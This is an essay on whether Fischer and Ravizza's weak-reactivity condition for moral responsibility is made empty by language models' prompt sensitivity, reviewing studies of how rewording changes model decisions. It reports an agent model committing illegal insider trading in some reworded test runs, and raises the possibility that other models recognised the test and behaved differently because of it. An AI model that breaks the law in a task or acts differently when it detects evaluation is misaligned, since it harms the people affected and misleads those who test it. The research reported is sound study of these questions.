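# Is Weak Reactivity to Reasons an Empty Condition for Prompt-Sensitive Language Models?

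## What weak reactivity requires

Weak reactivity to reasons is a condition in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, from *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Roughly, an action meets the condition if, in at least one possible situation, the same way of deciding would have led the person to do something else because there was good enough reason to. The condition is one part of their account of the control people need over what they do before others can fairly hold them responsible for it.

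Fischer and Ravizza had human beings in mind, but philosophers have begun to use their vocabulary for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models often change their answers when someone slightly changes the text they receive, sometimes even when the change should not matter. If doing otherwise in one possible situation is enough to meet the condition, such a system may look certain to meet it. Whether it does depends on the condition's exact wording, which is hard to follow without the theory around it.

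In that theory, people are morally responsible for an action if it makes them apt targets of attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. Fischer and Ravizza adopt this view, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, as a working hypothesis. Someone can be responsible without deserving blame, because they can be responsible for a morally neutral act, as Fischer and Ravizza (2000) point out in *Replies*. Responsibility also depends on whether the person knew what they were doing, which Fischer and Ravizza treat separately from control. Weak reactivity is part of the control requirement.

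### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control at the start of *Precis of Responsibility and Control* (2000), their summary of the book. A person has regulative control when they have the power to do one thing or another, and shows guidance control when they actually steer an action, whether or not any other action was open to them. Most people would say that controlling an action takes the freedom to do something else, which Fischer and Ravizza think conflates the two.

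Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, distinguishes the two kinds of control with two driving examples. In the first, a driver wants to turn right, signals, turns the wheel and guides the car to the right. The driver could have gone left instead, and so has both kinds of control. The second example is the same, except that the steering has a fault the driver doesn't know about. Any attempt to steer elsewhere would have sent the car to the right along exactly the same path, but the driver never makes one. This driver could not have made the car go left, but still guides it to the right, unlike someone whose sneeze or seizure jerks the wheel.

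One might reply that the second driver could at least have decided or tried to turn left, and that perhaps responsibility rests on that. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's examples from 1969 answer this reply by using an obstacle that would prevent even the decision. Fischer (2021), in *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna*, the authorised Polish translation of a 1987 essay, gives an example of this type. A villain who wants Brown to murder a neighbour has installed a device in Brown's brain to monitor it. If Brown had begun to decide against the murder, the device would have produced both the decision to kill and the killing. But Brown deliberates and commits the murder unprompted, and the device only monitors. Fischer judges that Brown is responsible, although he could not have done otherwise.

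If the device had switched on, Brown would still have committed the murder, and Brown could not have avoided it in either case. But direct stimulation of the brain would have caused it, rather than Brown's ordinary practical reasoning. Fischer therefore concludes that responsibility depends on the process that actually led to the action. He and Ravizza call this process the mechanism, though Fischer explains that he means roughly "way", not a separate component of the mind.

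Responsiveness to reasons is the same general sort of property as fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile, and to explain what that means we have to describe something that may never happen, the glass falling and breaking. The glass is still fragile if someone has packed it so well that it cannot break, because the packing does not change the glass itself. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, insists that non-actual scenarios matter only because they help to specify what the actual process is like, and not because the agent has any real access to them. In Brown's case, we imagine the device away, keep the ordinary reasoning, and look at what Brown would do if there were a strong reason to stop. Many other philosophers proceed in a similar way. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* gives the usual analysis, very roughly, as refraining from the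 action in a range of possible scenarios that contain a sufficient reason to refrain.

According to the official definition, as stated in *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008), an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza require that the mechanism be the agent's own to rule out covert manipulation, such as a neuroscientist secretly arranging for a person to respond well to reasons. On their view, people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves, on the basis of evidence, as the source of effects in the world and as fair targets of other people's reactions. A language model might well fail that test for reasons unconnected with how it reacts to prompts. The puzzle about prompts concerns the other requirement, that the mechanism be moderately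 reasons-responsive.

### Recognising reasons

Moderate reasons-responsiveness has two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choice and action. Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be *regularly* receptive to reasons, including some moral ones, but only *weakly* reactive, and the reasons it reacts to need not be moral.

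Todd and Tognazzini explain regular receptivity with a concert ticket. You buy a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. Suppose it had cost $5 million and you had decided in the same way. If you would have recognised that price as a sufficient reason (one strong enough to justify not buying), your way of deciding is receptive in at least a thin sense. But suppose also that you would not have recognised a price of $6 million as a reason to stay away. Anyone who sees that $5 million is too much should see that $6 million is too. Unless something explains the gap, Todd and Tognazzini think we should conclude that you are not responsible even for the $50 purchase.

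Regular receptivity rules this out by requiring an understandable pattern across scenarios. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, which uses research on autism to criticize the theory, describes the test that Fischer and Ravizza propose. A third party conducts an imaginary interview about actual and hypothetical cases and checks whether the answers are coherent. The interviewer has to allow for the person's own preferences, values and beliefs, so a music lover and a miser can set very different limits on price and both pass. The pattern must also be at least minimally grounded in reality. Fischer and Ravizza accept that everyone makes mistakes, and they leave it to judgment how much regularity to require.

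### The four clauses

For reactivity there is no pattern to establish. As Todd and Tognazzini set the condition out, a mechanism counts as weakly reactive just in case at least one possible scenario meets four clauses:

1. the agent has sufficient reason to do something else;
2. the kind of mechanism at work is the same as in the actual case;
3. the agent recognises this sufficient reason; and
4. the agent chooses and does something else for that reason.

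All four have to hold together in a single scenario. The ticket buyer shows what each one keeps out.

Suppose the price is still $50 and nothing that matters has changed, but the hall has printed its posters in a new typeface, and this time the buyer goes home without a ticket. The buyer has done otherwise, but nothing justified it, so clause 1 fails and the scenario does not show weak reactivity.

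Now let the price be $5 million, and let the buyer walk away because a hypnotist has planted an instruction to leave at the sound of a bell. Here there is a sufficient reason to leave, and the buyer leaves, but the episode reveals something about the hypnosis and nothing about the deliberation that led to the original purchase. Clause 2 excludes it. (How to tell one mechanism from another is a difficult matter in its own right, and the theory leans heavily on intuition there.)

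Clause 3 excludes a different sort of accident. The price is $5 million, but the buyer, who is deliberating normally, has not looked at it. A phone call then makes the buyer leave the queue. The buyer had a sufficient reason to do otherwise and did otherwise, but not because of that reason.

Todd and Tognazzini call the last clause crucial. A scenario that satisfies only the first three shows that the buyer can see a reason, and clause 4 adds that the buyer responds to it. One way to fail is simple weakness of will, where the buyer sees that $5 million is too much and signs the loan papers anyway. A less obvious failure is the buyer who sees that the price is absurd and would have paid it regardless, but goes home because they can't stand the soloist. This buyer recognizes the reason and refuses the ticket, but not because of the price. The price must also lead the buyer to choose not to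 buy. A buyer who faints at the sight of the price leaves without a ticket because of it, but fails the condition because they didn't choose to leave without one.

One ordinary scenario is enough for weak reactivity: the buyer sees a price of $5 million, takes it as sufficient reason not to buy, and for that reason does not buy. The scenario need not be likely, and there may be many others in which the buyer sees the reason and ignores it. Fischer and Ravizza justify this weak requirement by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. Many of their critics reject this claim. Fischer and Ravizza also never meant weak reactivity to be sufficient on its own, and the sufficient condition they defend in *Replies* combines it with the more robust sort of receptivity.

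The condition has two readings. The full reading includes all four clauses. The loose reading drops "for that reason" and, with it, the recognition requirement, so it requires only a scenario in which the same mechanism operates, a sufficient reason is present, and the agent does otherwise. The buyer who takes the phone call and the buyer who can't stand the soloist both satisfy the loose reading but not the full one. The buyer who leaves over a typeface satisfies neither, because even the loose reading requires a sufficient reason.

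### The 1987 version

The loose reading is not just a careless paraphrase. It is close to what Fischer first wrote.

The 1987 essay starts from a much more demanding condition, strong reasons-responsiveness. A mechanism meets it if, were there sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same mechanism operated, the agent would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and act on the choice. An agent can fail at any of these steps. Fischer mentions some delusional psychotics, who do not recognise the reasons there are, and some people with compulsions or phobias, who recognise them but cannot choose accordingly. An agent may also make the choice but be powerless to act on it.

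Strong responsiveness is too strict a requirement for responsibility. Fischer argues that ordinary weakness of will does not excuse anyone. He imagines going to a basketball game one evening. If there had been a sufficient reason to stay home, it would have been a deadline for an important manuscript, and he would have gone to the game anyway, knowing he should not. Surely he is still responsible for going. A thief who steals a book knowing that it is wrong and that they will be caught is an even clearer case, because they already have sufficient reason to do otherwise and do not act on it. A theory that required strong responsiveness would imply that the thief is not responsible.

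Fischer proposed weak reasons-responsiveness, which requires some possible world in which the agent's actual mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent does otherwise. A man who goes to a game despite a deadline meets this condition because a ticket price of $1,000 would have kept him away. A thief might refrain if the theft would cost the thief's life and the lives of their family. If the thief would steal even then, Fischer thinks the mechanism rules out responsibility.

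That definition doesn't mention recognition or include the words "for that reason". Fischer probably took both for granted, because the people in his examples are moved by the reasons he describes, and in the surrounding text he writes of responding appropriately to sufficient reasons. But taken literally, the definition allows the loose reading. The 1998 book tightened it in two stages. Fischer and Ravizza's restatement of weak reasons-responsiveness, quoted in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, adds that the agent recognises the reason, but still leaves open why the agent does otherwise. Weak reactivity, the successor condition, adds "for that reason". The phrase is Fischer and Ravizza's own. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, quotes their parallel account of responsibility for omissions, where they put it in brackets after the requirement that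 the agent act differently. In Clarke's own summary of the account for actions, the agent acts otherwise "on the basis of that recognition".

By then Fischer had long treated the older condition as provisional. The philosopher Michael McKenna notes that Fischer's 1994 book, *The Metaphysics of Free Will*, already presented it as a first approximation. The phrase recurs in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza 2012), the online edition of the third chapter of the 1998 book. Fischer had already reported a counterexample from Ferdinand Schoeman in a footnote to the 1987 essay. A madman kills a number of people with a sabre on the Staten Island ferry, and would have held back only if he had known that it was Friday, a holy day. Such a person seems far too irrational to be responsible, yet he meets the condition, because there is a scenario in which he has sufficient reason to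 stop and does stop. Fischer saw two possible replies. He could argue that a different mechanism would be at work in the Friday scenario, or he could restrict the kinds of reason that count. He left the matter for another time.

In 1998, Fischer and Ravizza instead put the extra demand on recognition, which is how regular receptivity came into the theory. Adding more scenarios would not have helped, because several strange reasons are no better than one. McKenna credits them with this observation and illustrates it with a woman named Edwina, whose willingness to help a man named Edward depends on whether he is wearing a Yankees cap, has just been singing a Beatles song, or smells of garlic.

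The phrase "for that reason" does not rule out the killer on the ferry. On the Friday he recognises what he takes to be a reason and stops because of it, so he can satisfy all four clauses. The demand for a pattern rules out people who respond to bizarre reasons. The demand that the agent act for the reason rules out coincidences, where a good reason and a change of behaviour occur in the same scenario but are unrelated. A system whose behaviour shifts easily and for no good reason will produce many such coincidences, so it matters a great deal which version of the condition one applies to it.

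### Which scenarios count as possible

Since one scenario is enough, much depends on which scenarios count. The scenario must have the same laws of nature as the actual world. Clarke includes this limit in his summary of the account, and Fischer had already assumed it in 1987. Critics accept it too. When Alfred Mele argued that weak reactivity is too easy to satisfy, he placed his example in a possible world "with the same laws". The scenario can therefore include something as unlikely as a $5 million concert ticket, but not brains that run on different physics.

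Strong responsiveness concerns only the scenarios most similar to the actual one among those with a sufficient reason to do otherwise, which is why the manuscript deadline mattered. For weak responsiveness, the scenario can be as remote as one likes within the limit just described. Fischer shows how unusual this is by comparing it with knowledge. Someone who sees a banana on a supermarket shelf knows that it is there, even though one can imagine a malicious manager who puts out plastic bananas, because that possibility is too far-fetched to undermine the knowledge. For responsibility, though, a far-fetched possibility can satisfy the condition. Fischer concludes that responsibility needs a looser connection between reasons and action than knowledge needs between truth and belief.

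Weak reactivity requires more than just any possible difference in behaviour. Fischer makes a very similar point in another context. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, he distinguishes an agent's ability to do otherwise from the mere possibility that something different should happen, perhaps by accident or through a random process. He is replying to William Rowe, who had defended an alternative that survives even in Frankfurt's examples. In many versions of these examples, some small thing could have gone differently. The agent might have blushed or furrowed a brow, for instance, which would have triggered the device. Some philosophers have hoped to base responsibility on such flickers.

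Fischer answers by imagining an agent who has no alternatives and supposing, for the sake of argument, that this agent is therefore not responsible. He then adds one alternative, an involuntary blush that would have triggered an intervention. He thinks this addition could not make the agent responsible unless it also indicated something about how the actual action came about, and he compares the hope that it could to alchemy. Rowe complained that Fischer had simply stipulated which alternatives are substantial enough to matter. Fischer concedes that his argument is not decisive, but says we can hardly expect better than strong intuitive considerations in this area.

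That dispute is about the alternatives open to the agent, whereas weak reactivity is a property of the mechanism, so Brown's reasoning can be weakly reactive even though Brown has no alternatives. But if an accidental difference in what happens is not enough to ground responsibility, it is also poor evidence that the process behind an action responds to reasons. Clauses 3 and 4 exclude such accidents from the full reading, while the loose reading counts them as reactivity whenever a sufficient reason happens to be present.

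### Prompts, weights and outputs

A language model is a program that receives a text and continues it, one small piece at a time. At every step it computes how probable each possible next piece is, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The text it receives is the prompt. In most products, the company that runs the service supplies part of the prompt, called the system prompt, which typically contains standing instructions about the model's role and what it should refuse to do. The text the model produces is the output. Some outputs are only displayed as text, while others are commands that another program carries out, so an output can amount to approving a payment or deleting a file.

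The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions. Sekatskaya (2026) explains in *Against Coercion* that engineers write this procedure but not the concepts or rules of behaviour that result from it. After training, the weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, and only the text varies. Most services also choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. This is a very clear case of the mere possibility that something different happens.

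The condition seems simple to apply to a language model. A possible scenario is a possible prompt, doing otherwise is producing a different output, and the mechanism is, provisionally, whatever the fixed weights do with the text. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The model rejects an application, then approves it after a clerk swaps two paragraphs. The swap is an irrelevant edit, meaning a change to the prompt that adds or removes no reason bearing on the decision. A model is highly prompt-sensitive if its outputs change in such cases. Does the changed decision show that this model is weakly reactive to reasons?

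Philosophers already use conditions of this kind to argue about AI. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 16 November 2026) lists five functional requirements for genuine digital agency, including weak reasons-responsiveness, and holds that the weak form is sufficient for both human and artificial agents. An agent doesn't have to pick the best action every time. It only needs a mechanism that can, in some alternative scenario, recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act accordingly. On this view, current models arguably show some reasons-responsiveness already. Sekatskaya's evidence is how models handle conflicting aims, not how they respond to swapped paragraphs. Developers ask models to be helpful, honest and harmless at once, and when these aims conflict, as they often do, a model has to weigh them case by case, much as a person does when a friend hands over a mediocre novel and asks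 for an opinion. But Sekatskaya cites page 44 of *Responsibility and Control*, where Fischer and Ravizza restate weak reasons-responsiveness, the version without "for that reason", which they go on to reject as too weak for moral responsibility.

Calling the condition empty for language models could mean several things. The strongest claim is that prompt sensitivity alone satisfies it, so that the loan model passes just because its answers are unstable. A more cautious claim is that models pass easily for some other reason, which might be that among all possible prompts there is bound to be one with an overwhelming consideration that the model acts on. A third is that weak reactivity is too weak for the role Fischer and Ravizza gave it, whether it is applied to people or machines, in which case Mele's human example would show the problem as well as any machine could. These claims need different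 evidence, and a critic can be wrong about the first and right about the others. Only the first depends on how unstable language models' answers are, which researchers have measured.

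## How much language models' decisions change with the prompt

The claim that prompt sensitivity alone satisfies weak reactivity depends on the premise that a model's output changes under almost any change to its prompt. This is close to true if any difference in wording counts, but doing otherwise requires a different act. A model that rejects the same loan application twice will usually word the two letters differently, even if the prompt is unchanged, because it picks words partly at random. It would do otherwise only if it did something different with the application, such as approving the loan or passing the file to a human.

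### Wording and acts

The same word can also express two different decisions. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) give an example in *OMIT the Action*, a study of how readily models recommend doing nothing. A driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down humanely. If the friend is waiting for instructions, the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. If the friend is about to do it anyway, the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first case and lets it die quickly in the second. A model that consistently favours putting the deer down has to answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so different answers here are a sign that the model made the same decision both times.

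A model that answers "no" both times is harder to classify. The outcomes are opposite, but each time the model recommends leaving things as they are. Lee and colleagues treat this as omission bias, a preference for inaction regardless of the consequences. Someone who distinguishes acts by what the agent does, rather than by what results, could reply that the agent did nothing both times and so did not act differently. Experiments with such pairs are therefore weaker evidence of doing otherwise than experiments in which a model either carries out an operation or doesn't.

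### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Early research on prompt sensitivity mostly measured how many questions a model got right. The best-known example, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* by Sclar and colleagues (2023), made prompt formatting a standard concern. They argued that testing a model with a single prompt hides how much its results vary, a point that Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) extend to moral decisions in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. Other researchers have also found formatting effects, some of them large. On one set of school science questions, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models.

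In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) object that much of this variation comes from the scoring. Many tests either search the model's answer for a fixed pattern or check only which option label the model makes most probable. If a new prompt leads the model to give the same correct answer in an unexpected form, these methods mark it wrong.

Hua and colleagues gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 differently worded templates each. They scored the responses in the usual way, and also had another language model, given the question and the correct answer, judge whether each response matched that answer. The two methods gave very different results for Gemma-2, a small model from Google. Under the usual scoring, its accuracy on the school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the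 model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Accuracy on mathematics problems also varied little with the template when an automatic scorer recognised equivalent expressions.

This is a good objection to many of the older numbers, but an overall score can stay the same while individual answers change, as when ten go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. For Gemma-2 on the science questions, all 12 templates led to the same mark on 86% of the sample. So about one question in seven was marked right under some templates and wrong under others, even though the model's overall score on that benchmark barely changed. Across all six benchmarks the share with identical marks was 73%, and on a set of very hard science questions it was only 52%. Weak reactivity concerns individual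 actions, so these shares matter more here than the averages.

These questions all have correct answers, though, and none requires the model to decide what to do, so we need to look at experiments on moral decisions.

### Relevant and irrelevant changes

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for such experiments in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well by imitating acceptable answers, and the answers alone would not reveal this. They also stress that moral decisions depend on many considerations, moral and non-moral, whose relevance varies with context. They call for tests designed to disprove a model's apparent competence as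 well as tests designed to confirm it.

To test whether a model responds to reasons, an experimenter needs to vary the relevant and irrelevant features of a case separately. A competent model should make the same decision when the prompt presents the same facts differently, but it may be right to decide differently when a relevant fact changes and the presentation stays the same. A single measure of "prompt sensitivity" that combines the two kinds of change is almost useless for this purpose.

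Researchers have paid more attention to presentation than to this contrast. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar 2026) surveyed 69 studies of models' ethical competence. Of these, 45 examined how a scenario's phrasing affects the response, and 28 checked whether models judge similar or repeated cases consistently. Nearly all of the studies used scenarios that had already picked out the morally relevant features, which makes the task easier than it would be for a model working through somebody's inbox.

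### Labels, details and narrators

The smallest changes to a prompt are to the labels on its options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) report that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" considerably affected models' moral choices. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold, because biases in how the options were presented had distorted them.

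But other small changes do very little. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They had a language model rewrite each post in 11 ways, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Some rewrites only removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. These rewrites changed 7.5% of the verdicts. When the models received the same post again, they gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. So these edits had little or no effect beyond the models' existing randomness.

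Changing the narrator had a larger effect. Verdicts changed in 27.3% of cases when the rewrite told the story in the third person, and in 21.3% when it kept the first person but removed the forum's typical language. Whether these edits are irrelevant is debatable. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that the core conflict had survived in every one. But even if the events stay the same, changing the narrator arguably changes the evidence about them, because the original narrator is a party to the quarrel and a sensible reader may trust a party's account less than a neutral one.

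On average, models were slightly more likely to blame narrators when a post was rewritten to include a sentence in which they defended themselves. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. This makes some sense, since refusing to consider that one might be wrong is a minor fault in itself, but it seems a weak reason to reverse the verdict.

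van Nuenen and Sachdeva found greater instability when they left the story alone and changed the instructions. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, and not after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message into the system prompt changed 22.5%, though models differed a great deal, from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1. Neither change gives the model any new reason to blame or excuse anyone. Models that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer were not much steadier: four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

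When the prompt contained the story but no instructions, the rate rose to 55%. This figure has the same scoring problem, because another model had to sort free-form advice into the fixed categories. Two people who sorted a sample of these responses agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the 55% must come from the sorting.

The rate of change also depends on what counts as a changed verdict. A model that moves from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault" has changed its answer but still clears the narrator. Across all 11 rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed, and 58% of those changes switched between blaming and clearing the narrator. So the answer to the narrator's question, whether they were at fault, changed in only about 7% of all verdicts.

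### Yes, no and close calls

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested a simpler change, whether "yes" or "no" stands for a given choice. The first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A second study with 490 participants confirmed this and also found that the models, except for GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" however the question was put, even when the physical action was the same. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet. The human participants did not show this pattern. According to 404 Media, the researchers suspect that companies introduce or strengthen the bias when they fine-tune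 models to behave as a chatbot should.

Huang (2026) disputes what this bias reveals. In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang argues that the model's view of the dilemma itself stays the same, and summarises effects of this type with a small formula:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

P is the probability of a given choice, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. One can read θ as the model's leaning on the dilemma itself. Its susceptibility to framing is m, which raises the probability under one framing and lowers it under the other, and s sets how sharply the probability changes with the leaning. The model's usual answer flips between framings only if the leaning is weaker than this push. For example, if m and s are both 1, a weak leaning of 0.5 gives a probability of 82% under one framing and 38% under the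 other, while a strong leaning of 4 gives 99% and 95%.

In the Reddit experiment too, irrelevant edits mostly changed decisions that were already close. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave each model unaltered posts 15 times each and scored how much its verdicts varied, from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (all verdicts equally common). They estimated that a rewrite would flip the verdict 15% to 25% of the time for posts that scored 0.05, and 35% to 55% of the time for posts that scored 0.4.

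Even if Huang is right that the model's moral judgment has not shifted, the decision can change. When a program carries out whatever the model answers, a "no" caused by the order of the options has the same effect as any other "no".

Lee and colleagues measured how often models avoid both the preference for "no" and the preference for inaction. They wrote 218 pairs like the one about the deer and gave them to eight models. Gemma-3 12B kept to the same outcome in 44% of pairs, the lowest share, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 84%, the highest. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family in all three comparisons. But Lee and colleagues deliberately picked controversial dilemmas, on which the models chose inaction in both versions about 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% for a random sample from the full pool. The eight models are also fairly small or old.

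### Agents that act

The most direct evidence comes from Libert and colleagues, who put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the role of an agent that must either take an action or not. In one scenario, the agent monitors an industrial plant and detects a leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the spill, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, the agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, the agent works for a financial company and can either tell a prospective customer how the company handles their data or send them a link to the privacy policy.

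Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario, rewording everything but keeping every number and morally relevant feature. Separately, they raised the stakes in five steps. They ran each combination of wording and stakes 100 times and recorded how often the agent took the action. A simple check could detect the action, so the phrasing of the model's reply didn't affect the count.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest gap between two wordings at the same level of stakes was 99 percentage points, meaning the agent almost always acted under one wording and almost never under the other. GPT-5.4 reached 97 points. Eight of the nine models exceeded 50, and the lowest, Mistral Large, reached 46. Chance cannot explain gaps this large with 100 runs for each wording, and neither can the scoring, so the irrelevant edits really changed what the agents did.

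These figures are each model's worst result, but stability depends on the decision as well as the model. Libert and colleagues also calculated an overall score for each model in each scenario, using the geometric mean of four components: stability across wordings, an orderly response to rising stakes, decisiveness, and choosing the right option once extra information had made it obvious. A failure on any one component therefore lowers the score sharply. On the chemical spill, Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.99, which leaves almost no room for differences between wordings. On the financial scenario, they scored 0.36 and 0.21.

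An earlier experiment in the same paper used a published scenario in which an AI system can engage in illegal insider trading. Libert and colleagues changed irrelevant details, including the names of the company, manager, stock and software tools, as well as the formatting and wording. Llama 3.3 broke the law in 0% to 88.7% of runs, depending on the variant. Across the four models that broke the law at least once, rewording had by far the strongest effect, formatting had a moderate effect and the stock's name had a weak one. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the law in 27,000 altered runs. These models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to recognise this well-known test. Libert and colleagues point out that they cannot tell which from their data.

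### Assigned personas and changed facts

Many prompts assign the model a persona, a role or outlook to adopt. Lee and colleagues used personas to find their controversial dilemmas. They told GPT-4.1 mini to reason as a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, an ethicist of care or a contractualist, and gave each persona 657 dilemmas in two versions, one with the question reversed. In 218 dilemmas, about a third, at least one persona chose the same outcome in both versions while another chose the opposite outcome in both. The utilitarian and the Kantian were on opposite sides in 166 of the 218, and the Aristotelian and the contractualist in only 12. So the persona changed the model's decision in these dilemmas whichever way the question was asked, and the disagreements were roughly what one would expect from the ethical theories.

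An assigned persona is hard to class as an irrelevant edit. An instruction to maximise well-being adds no fact about the deer, but it specifies which considerations the model should count. Similarly, if a bank instructed its loan model to put long-standing customers first, we would not call the resulting approvals arbitrary. A persona that consisted only of a name would be easier to class as irrelevant.

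In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed the cases themselves. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, and added a benefit of breaking it, a vivid description of suffering, or a personal tie. For example, someone might smuggle illegal medicine for their own child but not for a stranger. They asked each question in three formats and both orders, ten times each, and averaged the results so that the effects of format and order would largely cancel out. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A group of 132 people shifted by similar amounts, but the personal tie affected them most, whereas the added benefit had the largest average effect on the models. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors.

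Some of these additions are not new reasons in the strict sense. Describing a victim's screams makes more vivid the suffering that the original dilemma may already have implied, and some would say it should not change the decision. Averages also don't show how many decisions switched. A shift of 10 points could come from complete reversals in a few dilemmas or from slight changes in all of them.

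These 10 points are an average over hundreds of dilemmas, while the 99 points for rewording are the worst case for one model, so comparing them doesn't show that models respond more to wording than to facts. In Libert and colleagues' experiment, facts could matter just as much as wording. Averaged over all five wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, and in 2% when it came to half the customer's monthly pension. The rate noticeably went back and forth as the stakes rose in only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario.

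Libert and colleagues also added information that made one option better for everyone involved and gave the agent explicit permission to take it. In the financial scenario, GPT-5.4 then chose that option essentially every time, though its decisions had varied with the wording when the case was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show that a model can be stable under rewording and still miss a good reason to act differently. In the unclear version, it almost always disclosed the information, however the prompt was worded. With the added information and permission, it chose the better option in only about 70% of runs. In some of the others, it kept giving the customer details from internal documents after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors.

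### How far the premise holds

The premise that almost any change of prompt changes what a model does is false for every model in these experiments. Trivial details made little difference to verdicts on Reddit quarrels, and some decisions stayed the same under every rewording the experimenters tried. Much weaker claims are well supported. For each of the nine models that Libert and colleagues tested, rewording alone can shift at least one decision by 46 points or more. Rewording a whole scenario or changing the instructions is much more likely to cause a shift that large than changing a detail such as the weather, especially when the decision is close. The nine models are the newest in any of the studies, but they predate the releases of autumn 2026, so it is unclear whether the latest models are steadier.

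Weak reactivity requires only one scenario, so a critic might settle for the weaker claim. But the condition applies to the mechanism behind a particular action. Rewording the prompt changes what Gemini 2.5 Pro does about a privacy policy, but that doesn't show that rewording would change what it does about a chemical spill. For the models that never engaged in insider trading, the critic would have to argue that some untested prompt would have led them to do so. That is plausible, since the possible prompts vastly outnumber the 27,000 runs, but the experiments haven't shown it.

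## The argument that prompt sensitivity makes the condition empty

The triviality argument doesn't need a model that changes its decision with every change of prompt. For each decision, it needs only one change of the right kind, and an unstable model offers many candidates. Suppose the bank's loan model has approved an application. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The process behind the approval is weakly reactive if there is at least one possible scenario in which the same process operates, there is sufficient reason to reject the application, and the model rejects it.
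2. A highly prompt-sensitive model would reject the application under very many changes to the prompt.
3. At least one of those changes adds a sufficient reason to reject it.
4. So the process behind the approval is weakly reactive, whatever else is true of the model.

The same reasoning applies beyond loans, to any decision on which a model is this unstable. It assumes that changing the prompt doesn't change the mechanism, which we can grant for now because the weights stay the same.

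Premise 3 can be defended even if a model that is unstable under irrelevant edits never switches when someone only adds a reason, because the critic can combine the two kinds of change. The critic can take the prompt with the swapped paragraphs, which turn the approval into a rejection, and add a sentence saying that the applicant forged their payslips. Unless the new sentence happens to switch the model back, the model now rejects the application when there is a sufficient reason to reject it, though it may have ignored the sentence completely.

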